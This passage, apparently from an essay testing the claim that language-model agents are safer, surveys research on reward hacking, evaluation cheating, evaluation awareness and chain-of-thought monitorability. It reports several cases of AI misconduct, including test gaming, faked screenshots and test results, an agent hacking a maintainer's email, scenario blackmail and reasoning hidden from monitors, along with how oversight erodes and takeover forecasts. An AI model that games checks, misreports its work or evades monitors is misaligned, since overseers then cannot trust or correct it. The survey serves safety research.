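In the chest example, the developer tells the agent that its goal is to open chests and that keys are useful for this. If the agent then encounters many keys and few chests, it makes a new plan from the same goal, and the model can infer that extra keys won't help. The colour-or-shape problem is even easier to solve because the developer can say which one matters. Developers can also write limits in plain language, such as "Do not harm humans". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that natural language "effectively eliminates worries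 about reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization."

This is a good explanation of why an English goal beats a hand-written formula. The sentence draws on everything the model has learned about what people mean, which is far more than a programmer could put into a reward function. But this shows only that the model understands the goal. An agent also has to act on that understanding, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give an example of a language model that didn't. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to give helpful answers to harmless questions, and it then explained how to steal without getting caught. They count this as a possible case of goal misgeneralisation, in which the model learned to be helpful whether or not the question was harmless. The same failure could occur in an agent, since a language model reads its English goal.

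### The model that reads the sentence

By the time a user types a goal, the developer has already trained the model, and much of that training now uses rewards. When a developer rewards a model for repairing programs so that they pass their tests, passing is nearly, but not exactly, the same as being correct. If the model sometimes passes by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, training makes that trick more common too.

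Later, a user tells an agent running on this model to fix a bug. The agent's files give its goal as an English sentence, with no formula, but the agent may still fake the repair because the formula rewarded faking during training. The misspecification is now in the model's training instead of the agent's goal. Goal misgeneralisation can also arise in training. If correct code and accepted answers nearly always went together there, the model may have learned to get answers accepted, much as the other agent learned to collect keys.

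This is worse than the boat case in one way, because the user of a trained agent can't inspect the rewards that shaped the model. The user can read only the instruction, which is fine, whereas the people who trained the boat could read their own reward function and see what was wrong with it.

*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of plans to build AI mainly through reinforcement learning, explains that a model trained only to predict text picks up human habits, including taking a request the way the speaker meant it. When the next letter in a person's text is "a", training makes the model output "a" in that context, so the model learns to do what it sees people do. By contrast, a system that learns from rewards can know exactly how people behave without being inclined to behave that way. The critique treats today's language models as mostly imitative,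 but with small and growing amounts of callous behaviour as developers add more training for performance.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a related worry, that some future GPT-10 might develop its own goals and hide them in its plan for a Valentine's Day party. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. They also argued that the model's network doesn't change while the agent runs, so any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory file, where people could find it. This describes Smallville reasonably well, but it doesn't fit a trained agent, which learned by using tools and whose prompt lists the tools it has. Reward hacking also doesn't require a secret scheme, because a habit learned in training is enough.

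Kirk-Giannini answered the objection more directly in an online discussion of the paper, after a reader pointed out that training on human ratings could turn a language model into a dangerous agent. Kirk-Giannini replied that a model trained with rewards to act and then left to act on its own is quite different from a language agent, and directed the reader to the Smallville design. Kirk-Giannini allowed that some other ways of setting up a language agent may be no safer than ordinary reinforcement learning, but this would not refute the paper's claim that the Smallville design is safer.

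This mostly works as a defence of the design, although even Smallville ran on a chat model that OpenAI had trained partly on human ratings, so the difference is one of degree. But the reply greatly narrows the argument. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimate of how far agents reduce risk depends on how safe the agents are and how likely people are to use them. The reader thought that reward-trained systems would probably be more useful or more profitable, and that it would be hard to persuade the world to build only the safe kind.

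Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected their kind of agent to spread because it would be more capable than its rivals, easier to talk to and easier to understand, and because its safety would attract investment. Agents trained with reinforcement learning turned out to be just as easy to talk to, and more capable. The paper anticipated that poor performance would push money towards reinforcement learning, and suggested confining that training to modules for narrow tasks. Developers applied it to the central model instead. If hardly anyone builds the agents the paper defends, the safety of giving them goals in English matters very little.

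### Cheating when the rules are in writing

If the objection is right, agents with a lot of reward training should sometimes ignore instructions in ways that raise their score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for this in its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tasks in which a model has to find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers, by exploiting security flaws in a simulated environment. Each task comes with rules and a limit on what the model may attack. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat. It had another language model read the full record of each attempt and mark any action that broke the rules or limits. AISI checked this monitor against cheating it had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's results as lower bounds because the monitor can still miss cases.

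Every model AISI tested tried to cheat some of the time. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking the machine the model was running on, and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

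When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and often as allowed. AISI thinks some of this may be genuine misunderstanding. If so, written rules also fail because the model and the person who wrote the rule interpret the same words differently. AISI found no clear trend between capability and how often a model cheats, and concluded that the details of a model's training have a large influence.

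Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

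METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

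Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from agents that companies use in-house, and METR published the results in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived the people running them, or both, and 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the job was done. Another accidentally saw the correct answer, then widened its margin of error so that its result wouldn't look too precise.

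None of this shows that rewards are the cause, but comparing related models with different training gives better evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of open models in eight situations where they could cheat. The second model in each pair had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. In one situation, the model has to complete several tasks stored in text files, but one file is empty, and a loose check looks only for an answer in the right format. The model cheats if it makes up an answer instead of reporting the missing task. In another, the model writes a program, but one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so the model can pass every test only by making the program reproduce the error.

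In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning cheated more, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others, which makes sense because much of this training was on coding and mathematics. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular tricks in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Some of the earlier models also did worse on the harder tasks, so they may not always have got far enough to have a chance to cheat.

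Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a bigger gap between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after pretraining, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight into reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to build and test a prediction program in five steps. It read the script that would check its work, worked out that the script never opened the program, and submitted invented test results along with an empty file. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because the two models differ throughout their later training, including the reinforcement learning, and Thaman ran only 75 tasks and chains of tasks on each. But the direction of the gap agrees with the other study.

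Reward training doesn't make cheating inevitable, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest cheating rate of the thirteen models Thaman tested, 0%, even though Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. Some models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, which suggests that they avoid cheating mainly when they can still complete the tasks honestly.

The most direct test of the plain-language premise comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who also told the models not to use the particular trick available in each situation. This reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had cheated little to begin with. Cheating fell almost to zero in a task about meeting a sales quota, but much less in the coding tasks. The instructions also named the exact trick, which users usually can't do because they don't know the tricks in advance. Thaman got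 a larger and more dependable reduction, 87.7%, by changing the environment, for instance by removing access to files that only the grader needed. Plain instructions help, but someone relying on them would still want to restrict access to such files.

### Christiano's forecast and his warning

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano wrote that agents like Auto-GPT seemed able to reach human-level usefulness "before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking". He expected even the models of that time to avoid sub-plans that people considered unacceptable.

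Whether agents have reached human-level usefulness is debatable, but serious reward hacking has certainly arrived. An agent trying to break into its testers' systems from an outside server is a clear case. However, Christiano was describing agents without end-to-end reward training, and the DeepSeek comparison fits his reasoning, since the model that learned mainly from examples rarely cheated. Still, he was forecasting what people would see as agents scaled up, and the agents that scaled up did have end-to-end reward training.

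Cheating has also become more deliberate than the boat's. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that older systems usually found their tricks by trying things at random, while recent models often reason about how a grader works and then take several steps to exploit it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini counted on a model's common sense to rule out flipping the brick, but the same common sense helps a model work out that a checker never opens the file.

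In November 2026, Christiano gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he said in the opening that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026), a Forbes Australia report, connects the warning to training. It reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, called training on human ratings a temporary fix because it gives a system an incentive to score highly and does not teach it to genuinely help people.

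His example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, during an AISI test. When the project's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done, created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable, and hacked a maintainer's email.

The three-year figure is one expert's judgement, and it depends on both his views about rewards and how fast he expects AI to improve. He gave a more detailed view in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This doesn't contradict what he wrote in 2023, because developers went on to train agents in the way he had hoped to avoid.

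### Teaching principles in words

Developers can also use language to steer a model during training, by putting principles into the text it learns from instead of relying on a user's instructions to supply them later. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models, using made-up scenarios in which an AI agent can get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

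The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about ten thousand similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they trained it on new answers in which the AI also explains the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets used the same kind of scenario and showed the AI behaving well, so the explanations seem to account for most of the further drop.

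In the most efficient training material, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should think and behave. This material wasn't about AI agents, yet it worked as well as the best training on the scenarios themselves while using about one twenty-eighth as much text. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate went back up to 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

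Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the blackmail, and their answer complicates the main objection to English goals. They doubt that rewards were responsible. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so in an unfamiliar situation with tools, the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and in many stories the AI is dangerous. Misbehaviour was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. An agent built on a pure text predictor, as Brandes recommended, could have the same problem, because it would have learned to imitate the villains in human writing too.

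These results support a modified version of the premise. Values written in plain language can change how a model behaves, even in situations unlike those in its training, but they did so here because a developer trained the model on them. A user who types "do not harm humans" into a prompt has much less influence. The scenarios tested blackmail and sabotage, and a model that refuses to blackmail anyone might still cheat on a coding test.

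How well such training generalizes depends on the training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to the test improved the model's test score but not its results on separate audits, which makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The experimental model trained on advice about users' dilemmas had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, ahead of the models trained on scenarios similar to the test.

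## Reading an agent's plans and reasoning

Developers cannot be sure that training a model to have good values worked in every situation, and users cannot be sure that an agent will follow their rules. Both would worry less if they could read what an agent intends before it acts. The argument's next premise is that they can, because a language-model agent keeps its plans in ordinary English.

### A readable plan can be incomplete

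Suppose a company asks an agent to book a hotel for a visiting speaker. The agent writes a plan to find three hotels near the venue, drop any over budget, and take the best-reviewed of the rest. It then books the first hotel on its list. Suppose also that the model inside the agent tends to favour whatever comes first in a list, and that this settled the choice because the reviews were close.

This plan is legible, because anyone can read it, but it isn't faithful, because it omits what drove the choice. Monitorability is whether an observer can use the text to catch misbehaviour, and here it depends on the kind of misbehaviour. An accountant worried about overspending can compare the plan with the bill. Someone who suspects favouritism learns nothing from the plan and would have to shuffle the list and run the agent again.

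Safety depends mostly on monitorability, which often covers more than written reasoning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. An agent with useless reasoning text may therefore still be monitorable through the commands it runs. An agent whose text leaves out many small influences on its decisions may also be monitorable, as long as it can't carry out a harmful plan without writing the plan down.

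### The case from stored sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini begin by noting that neural networks are hard to understand. A network's adjustable numbers don't correspond one by one to things in the world, and a single artificial neuron may store information about both dogs and cars. This makes a system's choices hard to predict. In a 2016 match game, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which live commentators took for a mistake but which turned out to be pivotal. A system that acts for reasons nobody can follow might also find ways of defeating people that nobody has thought of.

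Human brains are about as hard to read at the level of neurons as artificial neural networks are, but people explain one another by their reasons. We say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. The law relies on such explanations when investigators look into hiring discrimination or police violence by asking those involved what they did and why. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language-model agent allows the same kind of explanation, because its beliefs, goals and plans are sentences in a file and the program around the model determines how it uses them.

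A harmful plan would then have to appear in text. Brandes made much the same point about chains of calls to a language model. Each call starts with only its prompt, so a scheme that takes many calls has to be passed from one to the next in writing, where a person can find it.

An agent's written plans reveal more about its behavior than the comparison with human reasons suggests. A police officer questioned by an investigator explains his actions afterwards, and the explanation may be false. In Smallville, the next model call reads the plan file, so changing the plan changes what the character does. Text passed between calls therefore helps produce the agent's behavior, though it may not fully explain it.

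The guarantee doesn't cover the network's computation within a call, which is as unreadable as AlphaGo's. The strength of the premise therefore depends on how much a model can work out in a single call, which in 2023 was not much.

One reader of the paper objected that English words in a file need not have their English meaning. Someone could modify BabyAGI so that it stored every task as its opposite and reversed it before acting. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the program would still determine what the words do, so a person who knew the program could translate them. This is right for code that people write, but in a trained agent much of the link between the notes and the behaviour comes from training, and there is no code that shows what a phrase has come to mean.

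Another reader asked how much of what somebody believes can be put into text. A person making a plan draws on everything in their head as well as their notes, whereas the agent's files hold only the notes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubted that people's access to their own beliefs is so different from reading text, and suggested that entries in the file could be given probabilities. But the model also brings many habits and assumptions of its own to the file, much as a new employee does to a written job description. If the plan is to order from a reliable supplier, the file may not show what the model counts as reliable.

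### A model with aims of its own

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought it unlikely that a strong model inside an agent would secretly pursue its own aims, and in the online discussion they described what this would require. The model receives prompts from hundreds of thousands of people every day and keeps no memory of each one after answering. Occasionally it is asked to rate the importance of some sentences. From this it would have to work out that the prompt came from an agent able to act in the world, devise a way to steer that agent, and leave itself a note that a later call could find and use but people could not.

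The reader who had raised the worry answered that an agent can't become highly capable without learning from its own attempts at hard problems. Those lessons reach the model through training or through its prompts, and either way they give it information about the agent it is part of. The reader thought a model could easily guess that it was part of an agent even without such training, because a prompt that lists the ideas the model would have tried first, and why each one failed, looks very much like a prompt from inside an agent's loop. Aims, unlike plans, also don't have to be written down. If training has left a model with some aim, every call starts with that aim because every call uses the same network.

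The reader conceded that the reply might hold for a model that nobody had trained as an agent and that stayed unchanged while it ran. But developers would have to choose such a model deliberately and give up a lot to do so, and the reader didn't expect them to. Developers instead shifted to trained agents.

Today's models therefore don't have to infer that they are driving an agent. They often also consider whether someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, before its release in November 2026. The model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

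A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and alignment tests often look artificial enough that a careful person would wonder too. Anthropic's own measurement sets a higher bar. An investigator with tools for examining the network's internal state reviews each record of an automated audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this connects to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's records reached that score, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

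A small experiment on a sister model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment used one environment, and a model might reasonably read the added line as a hint that cheating is out of bounds.

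None of this shows that any model has hidden aims. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini meant their reply to work even if one did, and its claim that the model has no idea of its situation no longer holds. Their claim that a long plan has to be stored or worked out somewhere people can look still holds. Readable reasoning also matters more once models can recognise tests, because good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

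### Whether the text reflects the reasoning

In Smallville, one model call wrote a plan and another read it. Most reasoning in current agents is chain of thought, which the model writes for its own use. It can be longer and more revealing than a plan in a file, but no programmer decided what each part does.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can mislead. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models tended to choose (A) on the new question and wrote a plausible argument for it without mentioning the pattern. Across thirteen kinds of task, accuracy dropped by as much as 36%.

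Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of this result, tried to reproduce it on GPT-4, and couldn't. The check was reasonable but settles little. If GPT-4 ignored the pattern, there was no influence for it to leave out of its reasoning, so the test doesn't show whether it reports the influences that do affect it. The experiment by Turpin and colleagues concerns a small nudge that a model can follow without reasoning, whereas planning a theft or a long deception takes much more working out.

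This difference is central to the modern case for reading chains of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere argue that AI systems that think in human language give people an unusual chance to look for the intent to misbehave. On a hard enough task, a model needs the text as working memory, so the reasoning that matters has to appear in it. On easier tasks, the model may write its reasoning down only out of habit, which is easier to lose. Korbak and colleagues say the method already misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

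In later tests reported in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read an agent's reasoning do better in practical settings than monitors that see only its actions. Longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the model's answers also helps. The models are generally but not perfectly monitorable.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) gave agents a hidden side task alongside their assigned one and tested whether a monitoring model would notice. With GPT-5 as the agent, access to its reasoning raised the monitors' detection rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain part of the difference, but monitors also caught Claude very often without seeing any reasoning. Monitors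 that saw only actions seemed to do better the more capable they were relative to the agent. Readable reasoning therefore helps most when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees, which is the situation that worries people.

The text can also be false. When peralice first ran Fable 5.2 on a set of cheating tests, a grading program flagged some runs as cheating, but the model described its work so convincingly that the grader looked mistaken. Closer inspection showed that the description didn't match the code. The description was an account of finished work, not a chain of thought, but the case shows why investigators compare statements with documents. Agents leave plenty of documents to check, such as the code in this case.

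Another limit is that companies hold the full reasoning of commercial agents, whereas the 2023 writers pictured a text file that anyone could open. Outsiders may see a summary, as METR did with Claude, or only a report, as when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its models' risks. A company may therefore be able to monitor its model when a regulator or customer cannot.

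In May 2026 UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a broad assessment by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, non-profit groups and universities. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, gave a personal view that oversight was "pretty decent", since people could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad. But *Loss of Oversight* concludes that current methods rest on foundations that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes, and it identifies more than twenty ways this could happen.

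### How much a model can do without writing

The argument that harmful plans must pass through text assumes that models can't do much reasoning without writing it out. Researchers test this by having a model answer immediately, without any written reasoning, and measuring how hard a problem it can solve. They report the result as a time horizon, as METR does for software tasks. A longer horizon means that more reasoning can happen where nobody can read it.

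Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, helped make this measurement systematic. Its paper *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of roughly three minutes without chain of thought. The time horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019, which was slow enough to be fairly comforting. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that it could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach half an hour by the end of the decade.

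In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which probably reached half an hour, or close to it, more than three years early. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. For mathematics, AISI first estimated 30 minutes, then reported in December that Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, competition problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. According to 凤凰网科技, which gives the 40-minute figure, no model AISI had tested before had managed more than the equivalent of about six minutes.

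The estimates are rough because the usual method works poorly when a model rarely fails. It fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which success falls to 50%. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks in the follow-up, so there were hardly any failures on long tasks to fit, and the curve gave a horizon of about two and a half hours. The researchers didn't believe this, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes. When they instead dropped the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied, they got about nine minutes.

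One reader questioned the assumption behind the imaginary benchmarks, and the researchers agreed that they needed more tests with long tasks. They also showed that the estimate depends heavily on the number of benchmarks added, and that it is more than an hour with only one. But nearly every version of the calculation puts Astra well above GPT-5.5.

Astra also improved on tasks that were thought to require written reasoning because each step depends on the one before. In one benchmark, the model follows a chain of up to ten lookups, where each answer determines the next lookup. Without writing anything, GPT-5.5 got 63% of these right and Astra got all of them. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples, the score rose from 28% to 92%. Scores on other tasks hardly changed. Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5.

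One commenter thought half an hour was plenty of time to plan something harmful, since somebody can decide in four minutes that they want to escape and think of a harmless-looking way to start. Another thought even an hour was too little for long-term planning against competent overseers, but doubted that overseers would be competent. The half-hour estimate is also for a 50% chance of success. If the model has to be right 80% of the time, the researchers' estimate for Astra falls to about a minute and a half. An agent that needed to get many hidden steps right in a row would be much less reliable than the half-hour figure suggests.

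Agents also run for hours or days, and on long tasks they still do most of their reasoning in writing. A plan that needs sustained thought would therefore probably leave traces there. The same benchmarks contain some evidence for this. In one, Astra monitored recorded cases for sabotage, with a false-alarm rate set at 1.5%. It caught 54% of the sabotage from the actions alone and 99% when it could also read the reasoning. But these results apply to the recorded agents, and a newer agent might reveal less in its reasoning.

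### Why the text is becoming less useful

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how four parts of development affect two proxies that are easier to measure than monitorability. The proxies are how capable a model is without chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought, for example by following an instruction about what the text should contain. A model that can do more without chain of thought needs it less, and a model with more control over the text could make it less informative.

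- Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, improves reasoning without chain of thought. The better a model predicts text, the more it can do without writing.
- Some changes to the network's architecture have the same effect.
- Reinforcement learning can give the model more control over its chain of thought.
- Training on text that other models generated can also increase that control.

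OpenAI's researchers call the proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The result for pretraining is a problem for the 2023 argument. Brandes and Habryka both warned that reinforcement learning would separate the text from the real reasoning, but better text prediction, which Brandes considered relatively safe, also lets more reasoning stay inside the network. Developers who avoided reinforcement learning but kept training better predictors would still have lost some of their ability to read a model's reasoning. Brandes's fuller proposal, to keep chaining models of about GPT-4's ability and not build stronger ones, would have avoided most of this loss.

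Astra is the clearest case so far of a model becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's own documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a model that performs better and is harder to oversee. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributed the drop to greater capability and ruled out changes in architecture and training aimed directly at the reasoning text. The commentary suggests that OpenAI overlooked the possibility that the newest training data contains many discussions of how laboratories monitor chains of thought. If capability alone caused the drop, the outlook is worse, because every developer is trying to increase it. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor.

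AISI's December results agree with this picture. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring depends on across their tests of unreleased models. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected in May. Recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning includes, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI saw this control when it explicitly told models to exercise it, and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. As 凤凰网科技 reports them, these findings do not amount to a claim that monitoring has failed. AISI still considers it useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

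Developers can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model learns to write reasoning that looks good, whatever it goes on to do. OpenAI has a policy of not scoring chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it discovered that it had done so in some training runs for several released models. Its investigation found no clear loss of monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. It is still worrying that OpenAI broke its own policy without noticing.

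This policy may also clash with another safety idea. Christiano hoped developers would reward agents based on an overseer's judgement of each step, not on the final result. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, notes that supervising the process in this way may require training the chain of thought. It accepts that this might be the right choice even if it makes the text less useful for monitoring. Some versions would avoid the clash by having the overseer score only the actions an agent proposes, not its private reasoning. But a developer who also wants to reward good reasoning may have to choose between training the chain of thought and being able to rely on it for monitoring.

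A change in architecture could quickly end people's ability to read a model's reasoning. In latent reasoning, a model thinks entirely in its internal state, without putting its reasoning into words. AISI's experts disagreed about whether such models will replace current ones. If they do, people will lose one of their best sources of oversight, and the companies may know this well before anyone else. Redwood Research therefore proposes that outside evaluators verify reports on "opaque serial depth", roughly how many steps in a row a model can compute without producing anything readable. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released products. The evaluators could rely on interviews and protected whistleblowers, without seeing the designs.

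### Compared with what, and for how long

Today's agents are still more readable than most of the alternatives that the 2023 writers had in mind. Systems like AlphaGo and Gato produce no reasoning in words, and neither would an agent that reasons in latent space. A trained language-model agent writes pages of mostly useful text and acts through commands that an engineer can follow. The best reason to prefer such an agent is now the evidence that reading its text helps monitors catch misbehaviour. The original reason was that an agent's beliefs and plans are the sentences in its files, which is true of Smallville's agents but only loosely true of anything built since.

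Christiano's comparison between a bigger model and a smaller one that does more of its work where people can read it has also gained support. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that a developer can often replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller model that reasons for longer, and get a system that is equally capable and easier to monitor. This is close to Christiano's claim about scaffolding, with longer reasoning in place of more elaborate software, and it is the most practical version of the premise that still holds. However, a company would pay more for computing on every task, and its customers might see only a slower and more expensive product.

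How long the advantage lasts depends on the gap between what an agent can do with written reasoning and what it can do without it. Suppose Astra's horizon without writing is half an hour. At the old pace of one doubling a year, a model would reach an eight-hour working day in four years, around 2030. But the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra was perhaps six-fold or more, and two more jumps of that size would be enough. These are crude extrapolations from uncertain estimates, and nobody knows what length of hidden reasoning would make an agent dangerous. Still, they suggest the advantage is more likely to last a few years than a few decades, and it could end sooner if latent reasoning takes over.

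An agent has to act to change anything in the world, so its actions will remain visible after its reasoning becomes less informative. Experts interviewed by AISI disagreed about whether watching actions, with the power to block or undo suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. METR found that monitors without access to the reasoning do worse against relatively stronger agents, which is a reason to doubt that it would be. Korbak, who was at OpenAI when Astra came out, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought was a core part of the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now".

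## How much risk the argument removes, and which risks it counts

The argument's fourth premise is that goals in plain English and readable plans make humanity less likely to lose control of AI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put numbers on this by taking an existing estimate of the danger and working out how far language-model agents should lower it.

### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks this risk into six claims about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them are true. The first (65%) is that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands what power would do for it, and beats the best humans at powerful kinds of work, such as science or military strategy. The second (80%) is that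 people have strong incentives to build it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini drop these two, because they want to know how dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be once it exists. That leaves four propositions, which they renumber:

1. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
2. Some of the systems that people put to use go on to seek power in this way and do great damage, which Carlsmith sets at more than a trillion dollars (65%).
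3. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
4. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be (95%).

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.0988, or about 10%

With the first two claims included, the figure is about 5%.

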